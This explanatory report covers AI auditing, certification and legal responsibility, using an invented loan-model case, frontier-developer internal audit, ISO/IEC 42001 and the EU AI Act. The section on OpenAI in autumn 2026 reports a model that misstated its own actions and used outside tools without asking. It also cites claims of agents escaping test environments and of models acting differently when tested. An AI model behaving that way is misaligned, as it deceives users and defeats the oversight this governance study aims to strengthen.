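# Internal audits, third-party verification and responsibility for the outcomes of AI systems

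## What auditing, verification, certification and responsibility mean

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and some of the organisations that buy those systems test them again. Audit firms, certification bodies and research groups now assess them too, sometimes by invitation and sometimes because a law requires it. People use the names for this work loosely. An "audit" may mean a week of querying a model or months of reading a company's internal documents. If the system later harms someone, the injured person, the company and perhaps a court will want to know who had noticed the fault, who was responsible for dealing with it and who has to pay. The answers depend a good deal on which kind of check took place.

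Most of the vocabulary predates AI and comes from product testing, accountancy and accident law. In an invented example, a software company (the *developer*) builds a model that scores loan applications. A bank (the *deployer*) buys it and turns down anyone who scores below a cut-off. The developer tests version 1 in January, an outside auditor examines it in March, and a certifier issues a certificate in May. In September the developer ships version 2. Between October and December the bank turns down 300 people with several part-time jobs who would have repaid their loans.

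### First, second and third parties

The usual terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains for testers, inspectors and certifiers. A *first-party* check is done by whoever provides the thing being checked. A *second-party* check is done by someone with an interest in using it, such as a purchaser. A *third-party* check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it.

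These boundaries differ a little from everyday speech, in which any outsider is a third party. If a company hires a consultant for its internal audits but controls the work, ISO still counts the audits as first-party. Consumer organisations count as second parties because they represent users, and regulators count as second parties when they apply product law on consumers' behalf.

The maker's January test is a first-party check. Its engineers run version 1 on the files of 20,000 past borrowers, all of whom repaid. The model would have refused 800 of them, or 4%, which fits the maker's advertised error rate of "under 5%". Of the 400 borrowers who had several part-time jobs, it would have refused 40, or 10%. An engineer records the 10% rate in the test file, and only a few engineers know about this weakness. The team takes no further action because the company advertises only the overall rate.

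An *internal audit* is also first-party, but the auditors did not build or run what they examine, and they report to the board or senior leadership. An internal auditor at the maker would have had a reason to report the 10% figure to them. The practical value of internal audits is disputed. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing", a display of care with little substance. The paper favours outside audits, but only where auditors have credible standards to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create for others, and that commercial pressure can push a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early.

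Outsiders may have no stake in the answer, but they often lack the access they need to find it. In the loan case, the auditor will learn of the 10% figure only by asking for the full test file or by finding the pattern independently. The bank could do its own second-party check by running the model on its past customers, but it decides not to because the maker has told it that a certificate is coming.

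### From evaluation to accreditation

Almost every scheme for checking AI includes the same five activities, which differ in who does them, what criteria they apply, and what they produce.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with access to the system | No pass mark needed | Test results |
| Verification | Anyone able to examine the evidence | One specific claim | A finding that the claim is true or not |
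| Audit | A qualified examiner, inside or outside | Requirements fixed beforehand | A report of findings, with scope and period |
| Certification | A third party | A published standard | A certificate, valid for a set period |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Requirements for certifiers | Formal recognition of the certifier |

*Evaluation* is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The maker's 4% and 10% are both evaluation results, but they don't establish whether the model is good enough.

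*Verification* checks whether a claim is true. ISO uses the word for claims about past events or results already obtained, and uses *validation* for claims about an intended future use. An outsider could therefore verify that version 1 refused 4% of those 20,000 borrowers. Checking whether it will do as well on the bank's applicants next winter would be validation, which is harder.

An *audit* is a systematic examination of evidence against requirements that the parties agree on beforehand. In March the auditor interviews the maker's staff, reads summary test results and runs the model on 500 files from the same pool of borrowers. The auditor reports to the maker's management that they found nothing to contradict the "under 5%" claim, but warns that the sample included only ten people with several jobs, too few to draw any conclusion about them. The auditor recommends a new test on this group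 before the maker changes how the model processes income.

*Certification* adds a decision and a public statement. The certifier reviews the evidence, decides that version 1 meets a published standard for credit models, and issues a one-page certificate valid for three years. If the maker had issued the statement itself, ISO would call it a *declaration*. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, cover an organisation's management rather than a single model. For some products, EU law requires a certificate from a "notified body" designated by a member state. In *accreditation*, an accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not assess the loan model itself.

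ISO's umbrella term for all this is *conformity assessment*, which means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. In product law, the term more narrowly means the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets legal requirements.

### What a certificate leaves out

An audit report and a certificate may rest on the same evidence but give readers very different information. An auditor can report bad or mixed findings, or leave a question open. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, how much confidence it deserves, its reasoning, the conditions under which its conclusion holds and what the company should fix. A certificate states only that what was certified meets the requirements. Because a certifier issues one only after reaching that conclusion, a failed application usually leaves the public nothing to read.

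Audit reports and certificates also have different readers. The reports are often restricted, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and executives see the full text while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. A certificate's main use is to inform people who will never see the findings. A small bank, for example, cannot repeat a forty-page examination for every piece of software it buys, but it can use the certificate as a shared reference point.

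In the loan case, the auditor's warning about people with several jobs gets lost at this step. The certifier has read it and correctly concluded that the standard sets no requirement for that group. The bank's purchasing department receives one page with a logo and a date. By the end of May, the maker's engineers know of a 10% error rate, and the auditor and the certifier know of a gap in the evidence. The bank knows only that the model has a certificate, although nobody has made a false statement.

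Accountants call a related problem the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. ISO states that the assurance in a statement of conformity is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also differ in how sure they claim to be. Accountants have long distinguished two levels of assurance, which a hurried reader can confuse. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for work on matters other than past financial figures, defines both. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level. The conclusion is worded positively, stating that in the auditor's opinion the company has complied in all material respects.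 For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, with something like "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied.

In the March audit, the model refuses 19 of the 500 files, or 3.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1% to 5.5%, so the true rate could be above the advertised 5%. The auditor therefore works at the limited level and writes only that nothing contradicted the claim. With 5,000 files and the same share of refusals, the interval would run from about 3.3% to 4.3%, and the auditor could defend a positive opinion on the claim.

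Sample size matters even more for people with several jobs. The sample of 500 includes only ten of them. If the model wrongly refuses one in ten such people, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that it wrongly refuses none of the ten, which is what happens here. A sample of 5,000 would have included around a hundred such people and would almost certainly have revealed the pattern.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test selectively, use judgement, and rely mostly on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts: how prone the information is to error before any controls are applied, how likely the company's own controls are to miss an error, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. The auditor can directly reduce only the third. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are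 also unsuitable for limited assurance. An auditor therefore cannot confirm that "the model is fair" at either level until somebody specifies which error rates may differ, between which groups and by how much.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They expect audits at the lower levels to catch some errors but to be less likely to detect fraud.

### When the system changes after the check

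IAASB notes that auditors' conclusions on a process ordinarily cover only the period they examined, with no view on whether the process will keep working. This is usually tolerable for a payroll department, which changes slowly, but AI systems often change faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. This can happen even if the model itself stays the same, because a developer can switch on a new tool, loosen a filter or route some users to a different model. The system then behaves differently from the one the auditor examined, which Brundage and colleagues call *configuration drift*.

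Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI replaced the underlying model and then added image understanding and generation, all in less than a year. Other people's inventions can have a similar effect. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which used several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. Earlier audits of those models had not tested for this because people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do it.

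In September the maker's engineers make a more ordinary change to the loan model. To cope with messy bank statements, version 2 counts only an applicant's largest source of income. When the engineers rerun the January test, the model refuses 200 of the 400 borrowers with several jobs, up from 40, while results for everyone else stay the same. Total refusals rise from 800 to 960, which is 4.8%, so the advertised claim is still true. This time nobody looks at the breakdown. The maker tells the bank that it has "improved income handling" and tells the auditor and the certifier nothing. The certificate, which covers version 1, stays on the maker's website.

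The proposed answer is *continuous verification*, which means checking a system throughout its use. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of checks by how quickly each part changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as governance at intervals, a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. Findings would state the conditions under which they hold and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. The idea is partly familiar to certifiers. ISO uses *surveillance* to mean repeating checks so that a statement of conformity stays valid, and *suspension* to mean temporarily restricting such a statement. However, a surveillance visit the following May would have come five months after the last of the 300 refusals.

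Continuous checking costs money and requires lasting access to the system, and nobody can re-audit every small update. It also works only if somebody tracks the right number. Monitoring the overall error rate would have shown a rise from 4% to 4.8% and raised no alarm, while monitoring refusals among people with several jobs would have shown a fivefold jump within weeks. The bank has the data to see that jump from October, but no one there looks, and the first person outside the maker to suspect anything is a complaints clerk in November.

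### Causes, duties and liability

The question "who is responsible?" contains several separate questions. Most writers on AI distinguish them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm in war, cites a plain-language version from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something about it, and who is liable? Who is morally to blame is a further question, which a court need not settle.

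*Causal responsibility* is the widest of these. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count someone as causally responsible if they were a cause of the result, even a minor one. Their test is whether the person's conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. For most of the 300 applicants, version 2's income rule, the bank's cut-off and the absence of any human review formed such a set, so both the maker and the bank were causes. The update does not account for every refusal, because version 1 also refused one in ten people in this position and would probably have turned down about 60 of the 300. Their complaint stems from the weakness in the January test file.

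*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI, lists ways it fails: nobody assigns the task, two parties hold it at once, or nobody tells the person who holds it. For example, the certification contract might oblige the maker to report significant changes, but no employee has the job of reporting them. The bank and the maker might also each assume that the other is monitoring refusals.

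*Legal liability* means that the law can punish someone or make them pay. It usually requires both a causal link and a breach of a legal duty. One exception is *vicarious liability*, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing to cause it, so the maker of an AI system would normally pay for its engineers' carelessness. The model cannot be liable, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons. Porter and colleagues conclude that an inquiry therefore cannot stop at what the software decided.

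The most common basis for a claim in English-speaking countries is *negligence*, which is roughly carelessness that harms someone. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The applicants had no contract with the maker, but this no longer automatically defeats their claim. Nineteenth-century courts mostly let people injured by a product sue only whoever had sold it to them, until the American case *MacPherson v. Buick* removed that limit in the early twentieth century, according to an essay in the legal publication Lawfare.

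The loan applicants' main difficulty is that a refused loan is neither an injury nor property damage. Another Lawfare essay describes a general duty to avoid causing those two harms, with narrower duties for other losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend the general duty to economic and emotional harm when a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Even if courts did so, a narrow scoring model might not qualify. The applicants may have a stronger claim against the bank under lending or discrimination statutes.

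Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer is responsible for harm caused by an unsafe defect, however careful it was. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains that the injured person need not identify where in design or manufacture the defect arose. They must still show that there was a defect and that it harmed them. Strict liability, too, has traditionally served people with injuries or damaged property, so it suits someone harmed by a faulty car better than someone refused a loan.

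Whichever route the applicants take, they normally carry the *burden of proof*, which in most civil cases means persuading the court that their account is more likely true than not. This is hard when the other side holds the evidence, and some legislatures now ease the burden with legal presumptions of defect. Records of earlier checks can also matter. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable audit can help clear a company that behaved responsibly, though such records can also count against a company that did not. The January test file shows that the maker knew about the weakness, and the March report shows that an outsider told it to test this group before changing the income rule. The certificate helps the maker very little, since it covers a version that the bank was no longer using. It may help the bank somewhat more, as evidence that buying the model was reasonable, but it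 does not excuse the bank for ignoring its own refusal figures afterwards.

If a court finds more than one party at fault, it may divide the loss between them, which is called *apportionment*. A judge might put 70% on the maker and 30% on the bank. In some places an applicant can still collect the whole sum from either one, which must then recover the other's share. The division can be unfair if some of the responsible parties are not before the court. Porter and colleagues warn of "liability sinks", where the person nearest the accident takes blame that belongs further up the chain. Their example is the test driver of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. The equivalent at the bank would be a loan officer who has two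 minutes per file and sees a score with no explanation of how the model produced it.

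## Internal audit inside AI developers

In the loan example, an internal auditor could have taken the January test result to the maker's board before version 2 shipped. Internal auditing began in the 1930s, and banks, listed companies and public bodies now routinely employ internal auditors. AI developers came to the idea later. One detailed proposal dates from 2020, when the systems in question were mostly classifiers, and another from late 2025, when concern had shifted to models that might help someone build a weapon.

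### An audit procedure from 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a step-by-step procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. Most of its nine authors worked at Google. At the time, outside auditors usually examined products already in use, and they could only send inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers had used this method to find that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues wanted people inside the company to find such faults before the product was released.

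"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" borrows its audit methods from aviation, medical devices and finance. The audit checks a system against the company's own published AI principles, because no more formal standard existed. The paper acknowledges that critics have found such principles vague. Each of the audit's five stages produces documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
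| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map, system map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, ethical risk chart |
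| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Final risk analysis, mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

The list of possible failures follows a safety engineering method called *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which a team asks how each part of a design could go wrong and what would follow. A *model card* describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people, and a *datasheet* similarly describes the data used to build it. The risk chart rates each danger high, medium or low by combining its likelihood and severity.

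Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented consultancy, Company X, and two invented clients. One client runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome appears to be an annoyed customer. At the mapping stage, the auditors find a more serious problem, which is that the booth will fail more often for autistic people and for people from cultures where it is not customary to smile for photos. The datasheet then shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In testing, the auditors give the model examples designed to make it fail and find that it performs worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the company's fairness principle. The privacy principle is also at risk because faces are biometric data. At the last stage, Company X decides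 to retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and explain how it stores the pictures. With those changes, it can approve the project.

The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could help break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead. Raji and colleagues suggest that Company X might stall or cancel the project.

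The examples show how the procedure works, but they are poor evidence that it works under pressure, because Company X is fictional and nobody's bonus depends on the child-protection contract. The paper also leaves open how large a gap between groups is too large, which is the first question an engineering team would ask. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers normally set a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and hope that something similar will emerge for ethical risks. Until it does, two honest auditors could disagree about whether to approve the same photo booth.

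### The three lines model

In Raji's framework, auditors draw up the repair plan with the engineers and may write any missing documents themselves. This is practical, but the same auditors could be examining their own work a year later.

Large organisations try to avoid this by separating three jobs, in what is known as the *three lines model*. The first line is the people who build and run a product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk, security and compliance staff, who set limits, monitor whether the builders keep to them and object when they don't. The third is the internal auditors, who examine both of the other groups and report to the board, so that executives whose work they criticise can't suppress the report.

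At the loan company, the engineers who wrote the income rule were responsible for the risk of wrong refusals. A risk team would have required a breakdown by type of applicant before each release. An internal auditor would have asked who was responsible for checking that breakdown and found that nobody was, normally without rerunning the test.

The model fits AI developers less well than it fits banks. A safety team may train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, test whether the refusals hold, and then advise on whether to release it. The team is then both a builder and an overseer of builders, so even an excellent team can need someone else to check it.

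### Designing an audit function for a frontier developer

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, already pay outsiders to test particular models and to certify the companies' information security. But in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone checks the organisation as a whole, including whether it follows its own safety framework. They propose an audit function based on the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global body, and work through four choices a company would have to make.

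An auditor can examine the model, the technical systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing the model means checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities actually measure those abilities and whether the filters withstand attempts to bypass them. This gives the most direct evidence about how dangerous the model is, but it also costs the most, delays releases and goes out of date fastest, since attackers keep finding new methods. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, is cheaper because ordinary IT auditors know how to do it. It can establish whether the company would notice an attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed.

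Auditing decisions means checking who may approve a release, what they have to see first and who can overrule them. It costs the least of the three, and its findings last longest. But the paperwork can look fine while the procedures fail in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched until attackers used it.

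Auditors employed by the developer know its systems and can work on sensitive material without sending it outside the company. But outsiders will doubt their independence, and an engineer who moves into audit may review controls they helped design unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may also sell consultancy to the same client, and it needs access to secrets that a frontier developer has good reason not to share. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive on staff, who is responsible for the audit plan and reports to the board, with outside specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

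The IIA standards require auditors to reassess an organisation's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. The standards set no fixed interval for auditing any particular area, though yearly audits are customary where the risk is high. Yearly audits are slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly one release in three. A quicker review, which provides a lower level of assurance, takes six to eight weeks, or between a third and a half of the time between releases. Automated checks can run continuously, but somebody then has to audit the automation. More frequent audits also take engineers and safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the fastest-changing risks and the period after a serious incident.

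**What auditors may see.** Under the IIA standards, auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. This is difficult for a company whose model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could do great damage in the wrong hands. Gomez and colleagues sort the material into four kinds. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly harmless to share. Written procedures are more sensitive, because an attacker could learn from them how the defences work. Interviews and incident records are more revealing still, and the most dangerous material is technical: weights, logs and raw test results.

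An auditor can judge from written procedures whether a control is well designed, but needs interviews and incident records to learn whether anyone follows it. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but only audits of actual practice revealed that staff were not following them. If a company withholds technical material even under safeguards such as a locked-down computer room, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

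Most of these judgements rest on experience in banking, aviation and IT, because no frontier developer had a mature audit function to study. The ratings of cost and friction are informed estimates. The paper's strongest argument is that auditors who have seen only a company's policy can't vouch for what the company does in practice, which would hold for almost any auditor in any industry.

### What insiders have and what they lack

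Internal auditors can read a developer's failed experiments as well as its published ones, and can talk directly to the engineers who ran them. They can start work without negotiating a contract. Most importantly, they can raise a problem while the company can still fix it or cancel the product. They report to people who can stop a release, though they have no power to do so themselves.

Working inside the developer makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. Reporting to the board helps, but the board may also want the system released. An auditor who has just delayed one launch will also feel some pressure to approve the next. People outside the organisation cannot tell whether these pressures have affected the findings.

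The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but do not replace them. It says outsiders can confirm the company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Rerunning a test sometimes exposes a programming error or an unnoticed bias in the scoring. An outside reviewer may notice that a hacking exercise measures skill at puzzles more than skill at breaking into computers. But outsiders who work from documents learn how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

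The Forum's members are the companies that outsiders would assess, and it describes them as choosing when to bring assessors in and how deeply to let them look, which is a reason to read its position with some care. The position is still hard to fault, because a visiting team cannot supervise every training run or sit in on every release meeting. But that doesn't show the internal work is good enough to go unexamined, and Raji and colleagues, writing from inside the industry, describe internal audit as only one part of a wider set of checks. Some of those checks now exist. Outside evaluators have reviewed developers' own risk reports, and a new Illinois law will require auditors to assess large developers' internal controls.

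### OpenAI in the autumn of 2026

Two events at OpenAI, five days apart, illustrate these strengths and weaknesses. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. Jain said it was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking the user, at times using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

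This is close to the best case for insiders. They had the model before any customer did, they could compare it with the previous one, and the company acted on what they found. The decision had a drawback, since Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks unaided. The drawback may have been modest, though, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

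Researchers testing the product raised the alarm, and the head of the safety organisation explained the decision, so this was not an internal audit. Under the three lines model, the builders and their overseers did their jobs. The episode does not show whether anyone independent of both groups checks how well they do them.

OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve its newest model only after the Journal reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). An interview can convey the reasons for a decision, but readers cannot work out from it where the bar was or whether earlier models had met the same one. A cancelled launch makes headlines, while a launch that went ahead over a researcher's objection would probably leave no public trace, so one cancellation is weak evidence of how often objections succeed.

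On 3 October David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of its safety framework. He argued that leading AI companies should work like airlines or nuclear plants, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake does not end in disaster. He attributed recent failures, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, to people working quickly and loosely. He also warned that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and may behave differently afterwards.

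When a safety employee resigned from OpenAI, his main complaint was about the company's habits more than its rules. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices.

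OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026) and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). The Astra decision supports the second claim but does not refute Robinson, because a company can stop one bad model and still rush the rest of its work.

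The disagreement is about day-to-day practice, which Gomez and colleagues say an auditor can learn about only from interviews and incident records. A launch report may give every test result accurately and still leave out how rushed the testers were. Robinson saw OpenAI's practice first-hand, but he is one former employee with a strong view, and the company has an interest in denying his claim. An internal auditor could have tested it by picking a dozen past releases, comparing what happened with the written procedure, and asking the staff involved what they had skipped. The auditor's report would have given the board evidence beyond Robinson's essay and the company's press statement.

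### Sign-offs, risk acceptances and overruled objections

Internal checks also leave records that can matter a great deal after something has gone wrong. Raji and colleagues designed their documents partly for this purpose. The stakeholder map records who took part in a project and what each person contributed, so that someone can later trace individual responsibility. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects the documents needed to reconstruct the key decisions. US law requires medical device makers to keep such a file and to show in it that they followed their own design controls. Raji and colleagues proposed that AI companies do the same voluntarily.

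The loan company kept no such file. A court could conclude from the January test and the March report that the company knew about the weakness, but it would struggle to say which people did. Nothing shows who approved version 2 or what that person had been told.

Suppose instead that the company had required a signature at each step. Its file might then contain four more entries.

| Date | Entry | What it establishes later |
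|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The lead engineer sends the 10% figure to the head of product | Both of them knew from that day |
| 3 February | The head of product accepts the risk "until the next version" | Who chose to live with it, and for how long |
| 12 September | An engineer asks to delay version 2 until someone checks refusals by type of applicant | Somebody foresaw the problem and said so |
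| 14 September | The head of product approves the release without the check | Who overruled the objection, and what they had in front of them |

With these entries, the head of product can no longer say that the engineers kept the problem to themselves. The February acceptance does not help much either, because it expired with the next version, which did the damage. The engineer who objected has written proof of the objection, which is some protection against being scapegoated. The rejected applicants have evidence of carelessness that they could not have produced on their own, although the other obstacles to their claim remain.

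Because of vicarious liability, the company would probably owe any damages in either version of the story. The signatures help identify who within the company was responsible, which matters for dismissals and for any regulator that can penalise individual managers. They could also affect how a court divides the loss between the maker and the bank. If the file showed that the maker had sent the bank the January figure, the bank's share of the loss would very likely rise.

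Such records have weaknesses as evidence. A signature does not prove that the signatory read the document. Raji and colleagues also allow auditors to ask a team for missing documents after the fact, or to write them themselves. That is sensible for improving a product, but a memo written in November is weak evidence of what someone knew in September, so each document should carry the date it was actually written.

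A cautious manager may also suggest raising an objection by phone, because opposing lawyers could obtain a written one in a lawsuit. The obvious remedy is to require a written record before release that names the approver, lists open objections and gives a reason for overruling each one. An internal auditor can then report any blank entry as a finding.

The same logic applies to the Astra decision. Once OpenAI's researchers had reported that the model misled users about its own actions, the company could no longer release it without knowing about the problem. If OpenAI had released the model and a customer had been harmed, the researchers' test results could have become some of the strongest evidence against the company.

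## Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and the PIP implant case

A customer choosing between AI suppliers will not see their internal test files and sign-offs, but may see a certificate. The best known certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023. The EU's AI Act will add a compulsory certificate for a small share of AI products. Under both schemes, the certifier spends much of its time examining how the company organises its work. Medical device makers in Europe have worked under this approach since the 1990s. One of them, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), held valid certificates for years while it filled breast implants with unapproved silicone. Courts in several countries then had to decide what the certifier owed to the women who received the implants.

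### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An *AI management system* consists of the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation decides which AI systems to build or use, assesses their risks and corrects what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess how its systems could affect people, choose controls from a list and justify any it leaves out, run internal audits, and have senior managers review the results. DQS, a certification company, calls it the first certifiable management standard for AI.

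If the maker of the loan model applied for this certificate, the auditor would ask whether the company has a way of deciding what error rate is too high, who applies it, and what happened the last time a result was over the limit. The auditor would not judge whether 10% is too high for people with several jobs, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. A company with careful procedures can therefore still ship a bad model. Workday, for example, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while it defends a lawsuit alleging that its hiring software discriminates.

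A management audit could still have helped the loan applicants. Nobody at the maker was responsible for following up the March auditor's advice, a gap that a management audit is well suited to finding and that a test of version 1 could not have found.

A certificate also has a scope, which the company proposes and which can be limited to one division or product line. A certification logo on a supplier's home page may therefore not apply to the product on sale. The certificate also does not establish that the company obeys the law. BSI, another certifier, tells potential customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation, though it provides for the documented risk assessments and controls expected under most regulations. This warning is more credible than the rest of BSI's marketing because BSI earns money from these certificates.

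### Three years, three kinds of audit

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a two-stage initial audit in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. At stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether the management system is well designed. At stage 2, which the Alliance says typically takes one to three weeks, they look for evidence that staff use the system. The company then has to deal with any failures the auditors found before it gets the certificate.

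The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit. They focus on how the company runs, measures and corrects its system, and they check a sample of the controls. A full recertification audit follows.

This timetable comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and also applies to information security certificates. It was not designed for AI, and a developer may release several models between visits. Those releases would not automatically affect the certificate, because it does not cover the models.

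### Who checks the certifier

A company pays its certifier and can hire another one next time, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifier and can watch its auditors at work. The accreditation body does not repeat the company's audit, so it will probably miss anything the certifier's staff overlook on site.

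ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers' conduct but contains nothing specific to AI. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. IEC (2025), the electrical standards body that publishes ISO/IEC 42006 jointly with ISO, classes this certification as a third-party activity and says the requirements help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. According to a note in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), accreditation bodies can also use the document as their criteria.

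ISO (2025) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers who started earlier had no finished standard for their own AI expertise. A buyer with a certificate from that period has good reason to ask who carried out the audit and what they knew about machine learning.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor in the EU

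ISO/IEC 42001 is optional, but the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" AI system can be sold in Europe. The *provider*, usually the developer, must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical appliances sold in Europe.

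High-risk systems fall into two groups, and under the 2024 text of the Act, a system's group determines who assesses it. The first group covers uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. The second covers AI that is, or is part of, a product for which EU law already requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
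|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, if the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Listed biometric uses, if those standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment | Normally a notified body, under the product's own law |

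*Biometric* systems identify or categorise people by features such as the face, or infer their emotions. The standards here are *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a legal presumption that its system complies.

Credit scoring is on the list and is not biometric, so the maker of the loan model could assess it alone. It would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and sign. EU law would not require the March audit or the May certificate. The Act could still help the bank, because the maker's instructions must state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. On a fair reading, the maker would have had to tell the bank about the 10% figure.

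Self-assessment leaves enforcement to public authorities, which can demand the documents and impose fines. But they normally get involved after the system is on sale, and they first need a reason to investigate it.

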